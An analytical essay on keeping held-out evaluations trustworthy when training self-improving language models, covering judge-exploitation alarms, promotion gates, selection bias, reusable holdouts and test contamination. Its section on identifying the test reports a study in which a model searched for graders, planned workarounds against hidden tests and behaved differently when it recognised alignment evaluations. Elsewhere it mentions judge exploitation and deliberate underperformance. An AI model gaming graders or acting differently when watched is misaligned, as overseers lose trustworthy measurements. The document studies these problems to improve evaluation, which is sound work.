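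### A held-out score as an alarm

An alarm can also stop training on one environment while the others continue. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to build and repair web pages. Part of its reward came from judge models, so the researchers compared the judges' reward with a canary, an independent score from expert designers or from a judge kept out of training. Their rule quarantines an environment for human review if, over a set number of steps,

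slope of the judge reward > 0 and slope of the canary ≤ 0

Choubey and colleagues trained a system that included the rule, and they report no unresolved quarantines. They don't report how often the rule triggered or compare the results with a run without it. A diagram shows one environment in quarantine, but it may be only illustrative. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the rule prevented any exploitation.

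The rule as written is sensitive to noise. If both scores only fluctuated around constant values, it would trigger by chance about one time in four. If the policy was exploiting the judges while real quality stayed the same, noise would still make the canary appear to rise about half the time, and the rule would miss the problem. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but repeated misses would let the policy keep training on the exploit.

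Other results suggest that the judges' reward hadn't drifted far from expert opinion. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained model's in 60.0% of 400 comparisons on held-out work (95% interval: 55.1% to 64.7%). The trained model kept 62% of its gain on the main composite quality measure when tested on held-out task families. The policy could check its work against some of the metrics during each attempt, but the full graders ran on a separate service that it couldn't reach.

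### Should a held-out score decide or only veto?

A system can promote a candidate because its held-out score improved, in which case the score decides the promotion. Or it can select the candidate on other evidence and use the held-out score only as a veto, blocking the promotion if the score falls.

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, provide the best evidence for letting it decide. Their system edits an agent's written skills for working with electronic health records. It tests each candidate edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. Let F be the number of earlier failures that now pass, and R the number of earlier passes that now fail. The system also reruns the current skills to get F₀ and R₀. It accepts an edit only if

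(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 2. An edit with F = 8 and R = 1 has a net gain of 6 and can pass. An edit with F = 10 and R = 3 has the same net gain but fails the second condition. If several edits pass, the system applies the one with the largest gain.

With the gate, the agent's accuracy on a separate test rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Two versions without the gate reached 63.5% and 40.1%. Running the same tests but choosing edits at random gave 67.2%, so the rest of the gain came from using the test results to choose edits. Removing only the veto lowered accuracy to 81.8%.

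Moll and colleagues also added the gate to five other methods. It raised their scores on familiar types of task by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but their average score on new types fell by 0.1. A gate that uses familiar types of task can select for better performance on those types without improving performance on new ones.

The main argument against letting a held-out score decide promotions is that choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If four candidates each had a true pass rate of 70% and took an independent 19-case test, the best score would be about 11 points too high on average. *Third Eye* (2026) measured this bias in a small experiment on self-improving models. When the same results were used both to select and to score a candidate, the bias rose from zero with one candidate to 2.09 points with three. Moll and colleagues avoid reporting an inflated score by using one set of tasks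 to accept edits, another to choose the final version and a third only for the final test.

Using a held-out evaluation only as a veto gives the proposer less to optimise, but passing it is weak evidence of improvement. *Regimes* promotes a change that helps on the training examples unless the held-out score falls. A change with no real effect will pass such a veto at least half the time. In one run, a gain of 18 points on the training examples shrank to 4 on the held-out ones. Across five data splits, the final held-out gain was 5 to 10 points in four and 1 point in the fifth, where the rule had accepted changes within the noise. The choice of tasks also matters. *Third Eye* found that a gate that checked only for loss of old skills would have missed much of the damage to the skill being trained and to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

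The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a general reason to keep a test out of training. Its example is about detecting misaligned AI, but it also works for a skill. Suppose 10% of candidates have the skill, and a test passes 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it. Of 1,000 candidates, 90 with the skill and 90 without it pass, so rejecting those that fail raises the share with the skill from 10% to 50%. If training instead rewards passing the test, and candidates can easily learn to pass without the skill, the share may stay at 10%.

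The calculation assumes the developers draw each new candidate without using earlier test results. The post acknowledges that real developers use past scores to decide what to try next, which makes rejection more like training. Rejection can also be expensive because only 18% of candidates pass, so developers would need between five and six attempts on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held out of it, and that the choice affects what developers can still measure and the cost of retraining.

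A reasonable compromise is to let one held-out set decide or veto promotions and keep another for checking them afterwards. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports such a check, made after the system had promoted a new method for improving its robot-control software. The researchers fixed the comparison criteria in advance, ran the old and new methods three times each, and tested the resulting software on two held-out sets of tasks. The new method had the higher average on both sets, but three runs per method were too few to tell whether it was really better.

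## How does a frozen evaluation stop being a reliable check?

A curriculum can use one held-out set to decide promotions and another to check them, but the check works only if its scores keep their meaning. A frozen evaluation uses the same tasks and grading for the whole run, but the policy changes and engineers keep consulting the results.

### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose engineers save 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and test each one on 500 tasks. The standard error of a single score is

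√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the checkpoint the engineers keep looks about 4 points better than it is.

Checkpoints from one run usually take the same test and succeed on many of the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all 20 scores together, which doesn't help any one checkpoint to stand out. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the average overstatement falls to

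1.87 × 2.2 × √(1 − ρ)

When two equally good checkpoints get different results on one task in eight, the correlation ρ between their results is 0.75 and the overstatement is about 2 points. Each score still has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lucky set of tasks can make the whole run look better than it is.

Some checkpoints are better than others, so part of the top scorer's lead can be real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard result to estimate how much. If true accuracies vary as much as the independent errors do, the top score is on average 5.9 points above the mean, and only half of that lead is real.

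*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint across 24 reinforcement-learning set-ups. Picking each run's highest-scoring checkpoint gave scores 1.7 to 2.0 points higher on average than stopping every run after the same amount of training, and part of that difference may be real. But in supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) could not establish that picking a checkpoint by its validation score beats keeping the last one.

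*PragReST* (2026) chooses a checkpoint on one set of tasks and reports its scores on others to guard against inflated scores, much as Moll and colleagues do. But the same judge is used for the selection set and the training reward, so selection could still favour a checkpoint that exploits the judge.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that, when tasks are scarce, evaluators freeze the shortlist of candidates and then split a separate pool of tasks in two many times. In each split, one part sets each candidate's weight, and the other scores the weighted result. The average score over the splits estimates how well this way of choosing performs, not the winner's score.

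### How decisions leak information about the test

In a self-improving loop, each evaluation result influences the next candidate, so candidates can gradually adapt to the particular tasks in the test. Picking a checkpoint at the end of a run, by contrast, doesn't affect training.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much scores alone can reveal about a test's answers. Suppose someone submits random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then submits the majority vote of those sets. Each kept set is only about 0.6 points better than guessing, but the vote combines these small advantages. It would score about 55% after 200 random submissions and about 61% after 1,000, but still 50% on new questions.

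A gate that returns only "accept" or "reject" reveals less information, but still some. An edit that passes by luck stays in the agent, and later edits build on it. After 100 decisions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, and each could lead to a different next candidate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that the chance of a misleading result is at most the number of possible histories times the chance for a candidate fixed in advance.

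The number of histories is much smaller if the gate rarely accepts anything. The table uses this reasoning to give the largest error to expect, with 95% confidence, in the next score on a 500-task test.

| Earlier decisions based on the test | Possible histories | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 points |
| 100, with at most three acceptances | 166,751 | 13 points |
| 100, in any pattern | about 10³⁰ | 27 points |

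These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) measured typical errors in a loop where a 4-billion-parameter model rewrote its own prompt over 100 rounds. With 60 validation tasks, the validation score overstated the final gain by 6.8 points when the model could see failures from those tasks, and by 4.6 points when it couldn't. With 240 tasks, the overstatement was about one point or less in both cases.

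Hu and Tang found larger errors with smaller tests. In their loops, models also rewrote their own instructions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate tasks by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In one set of runs with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy didn't improve. In both studies, enlarging the test removed most of the error.

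### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what each use of a test reveals. It stands between the developers and the holdout, their term for the held-out set. Each time the developers ask how well a model performs, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout.
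2. If the difference is below a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and reduces a budget B by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee covers m questions, even if each depends on the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out, provided that the size of the holdout is at least a constant multiple of

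(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

Because m appears only inside logarithms, many extra questions cost little as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

In a test with random labels, the researchers selected 500 of 10,000 variables that seemed to predict the label and combined them into a classifier. When they used the same ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples to select the variables and test the classifier, they measured an accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true values.

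That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the proof's constants, answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, would require a holdout of nearly 14 million tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the holdout tasks are independent draws from the tasks that matter, and that developers never see the holdout in any other way.

In reinforcement learning, a curriculum keeps changing the training tasks, so the training score can differ from the holdout score even without overfitting. Each such difference would use up some of the budget. A separate development set could solve this, because the proof allows any other estimate in place of the training average.

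### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle: a researcher cares only whether a new model beats the previous best.

The algorithm stores the best score it has released. If a new submission beats that score by more than a step η, the algorithm rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and releases it. Otherwise it releases the old score again. With a step of 2 points and a current best of 60%, a submission that scores 61.5% gets back 60%, and one that scores 64.3% gets back 64%. The released score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions there are, which limits the number of possible sequences of released scores.

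With k submissions and n test items, and a suitable step, the released score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With high probability, the error is at most a constant multiple of

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack causes an error that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test tasks. The Ladder does far better when there are many submissions because its worst-case error limit depends on k only through a logarithm. That limit is still loose, allowing an error of more than 40 points for 100 submissions to a test of 500 tasks.

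In practice the Ladder did much better than that. One version sets its own step by requiring an improvement of one standard error in a paired comparison, and it showed only a small bias under the attack with 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to correct, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

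Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes independent test items and no other access to the answers. It also assumes each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A training system in which 20 agents search in parallel and share their results could therefore need about 20 times as many tasks.

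### What training pipelines use instead

Language-model training pipelines show little sign of using either algorithm in its original form. Hamm and Zhang compared the acceptance rules of many self-improvement loops and reported that most loops keep a revision whenever it raises the average validation score.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes the closest descendant, a method called REUSE. Like the hidden audit in SEAL, REUSE returns only the promotion decision, but it also makes each test stricter to allow for every history that could have led to that test. For example, with eight candidates per round and an overall error limit of 5%, a candidate at round 100, after three promotions, would have to win about 157 of 200 tasks on which it and the current system disagree.

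The researchers tested REUSE on a language model that adjusted an ordinary classification program for 200 rounds, with 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, the usual rule of promoting the best-scoring candidate made 75 false promotions and REUSE made none. The final improvement was almost the same, at 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false promotions did little lasting damage. REUSE has not yet been tested on coding agents or the later training of language models.

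Strict guarantees can also stop progress. In simulations, Hamm and Zhang required a margin large enough to guarantee that each accepted edit was a real improvement. With 100 tasks per category, only one edit passed in 18,000 runs.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a milder rule that compares the old and new agents task by task and gives extra weight to tasks that the edit breaks. Hu and Tang tested three other stricter rules and found that, over whole runs, none beat simply keeping a new version if it scores better. They suggest that a current version with a high score due to luck already acts as a hidden threshold, because later candidates have to beat that inflated score.

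### When the policy can identify the test

Even a test that nobody has used for selection can mislead if the policy behaves differently when it predicts that it will be graded. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. The study followed OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

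Metagaming became more common on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In one coding test, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and whether they would catch its workaround. Later checkpoints also searched nearby files for a grader more often. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments.

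The incentives in a test affected how much the model reasoned about the evaluation. When OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, this reasoning increased over training. It did not increase when OpenAI instead said that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

If a policy can recognize when it is being graded, the problem is much more serious for tests of honesty or obedience than for tests of skill. A score for honesty or obedience may describe only how the policy behaves when it expects to be graded. On a test of skill, knowing that a proof will be graded doesn't make it easier to find, though the policy could still aim its work at the expected checks or deliberately underperform. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent recognition. A frozen test often has the same format as the training environments, so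 the policy can learn the signs of grading without seeing the test.

Later training may hide the problem. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly fell.

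### Saturation, contamination and wrong answer keys

A test saturates when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show further progress. Halving a policy's errors raises its score by 25 points if it starts at 50%, but by 2.5 points if it starts at 95%. On a test of 500 tasks, 2.5 points is about twice the standard error of the difference.

The school mathematics benchmark GSM8K had reached this point by 2026, even for small models. Hu and Tang tested a prompt optimiser called GEPA with a 4-billion-parameter model that already scored 95% on the benchmark, and it found no real improvement. With 16 validation problems, GEPA reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse.

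A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered the training data. If a policy can solve 60% of tasks and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test, it scores 64%. Contamination can get worse even if the test never changes, because copies spread online and later base models train on them. Agents that search the web during training can also find the answers. Contamination may therefore inflate the scores of policies built on different base models by different amounts on the same test.

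Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a policy can reach by solving tasks correctly. If 20 of 500 reference answers are wrong, a policy that solves every task correctly scores 96%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. A score above 96% can therefore be a sign of contamination. Correcting the key helps, but it changes the test, so old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

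### Changing the test without losing the record

Engineers can replace a test and keep a usable history if they have saved earlier checkpoints. They run those checkpoints on both the old and the new version and report the two sets of scores side by side.

| Checkpoint | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 71% | 38% |
| Step 200 | 88% | 52% |
| Step 300 | 94% | 61% |
| Step 400 | 95% | 70% |

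If the engineers had switched tests after step 300, the recorded score would have fallen from 94% to 70%. With both columns, they can see that the policy kept improving after the old test had saturated. If scores rose on the old test but stayed flat on the new one, they would have reason to suspect that the policy had adapted to the old test, although the new test might instead be too hard or measure a different skill.

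The comparison requires saved weights and the same prompts, tools, time limits and sampling settings. Otherwise, the engineers could mistake a software change for a difference between the tests. If only the grading has changed, they can regrade saved answers without running the policy again.

Choosing checkpoints for their high scores on the old test can also make a new test look harder than it is. In the earlier example, the best of 20 checkpoints scored 54% on the old test but had a true accuracy of 50%. It would score about 50% on a new test of equal difficulty, so the new test would seem about 4 points harder. Checkpoints saved at fixed intervals don't have this bias.

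Hu and Tang tested a small version of this method. They scored the starting and current instructions from loops with 16-item tests on 64 tasks not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The scoring took 128 evaluations, about a tenth as many as the loop had already used. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

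The engineers should also decide when to switch versions before they see how the latest candidate does on each one. Otherwise they could choose the version that favours the candidate, which is another form of selection.

### Should the evaluation evolve with the system?

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue for an automated evaluation layer that adapts to the model and guides its further development. In their view, static benchmarks "quickly become outdated", and human evaluation can't keep pace with a system that improves itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's trial with a fixed reviewer supports their concern, because the reviewer ended up accepting every paper.

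The argument for keeping an evaluation fixed is that a changing one can hide the system's own faults. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected, the evaluator's blind spots may grow with each round. They want developers to treat the evaluator as part of the system and track every change to it, though they note that a fixed evaluator can also be biased. Hamm and Zhang's guarantees hold only while the evaluator stays fixed.

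Hamm and Zhang also found a benefit of fixed references in simulated loops where improving one skill often harms another. When the gate compared each skill only with its current level, at least one skill fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs when the gate compared each skill with its frozen starting score instead.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the danger comes from letting the training loop influence its own evaluation. New tasks can keep a test from saturating without that risk if people outside the loop choose them without regard to which candidate would benefit. Keeping a fixed set of older tasks as well would still reveal skills the policy has lost.
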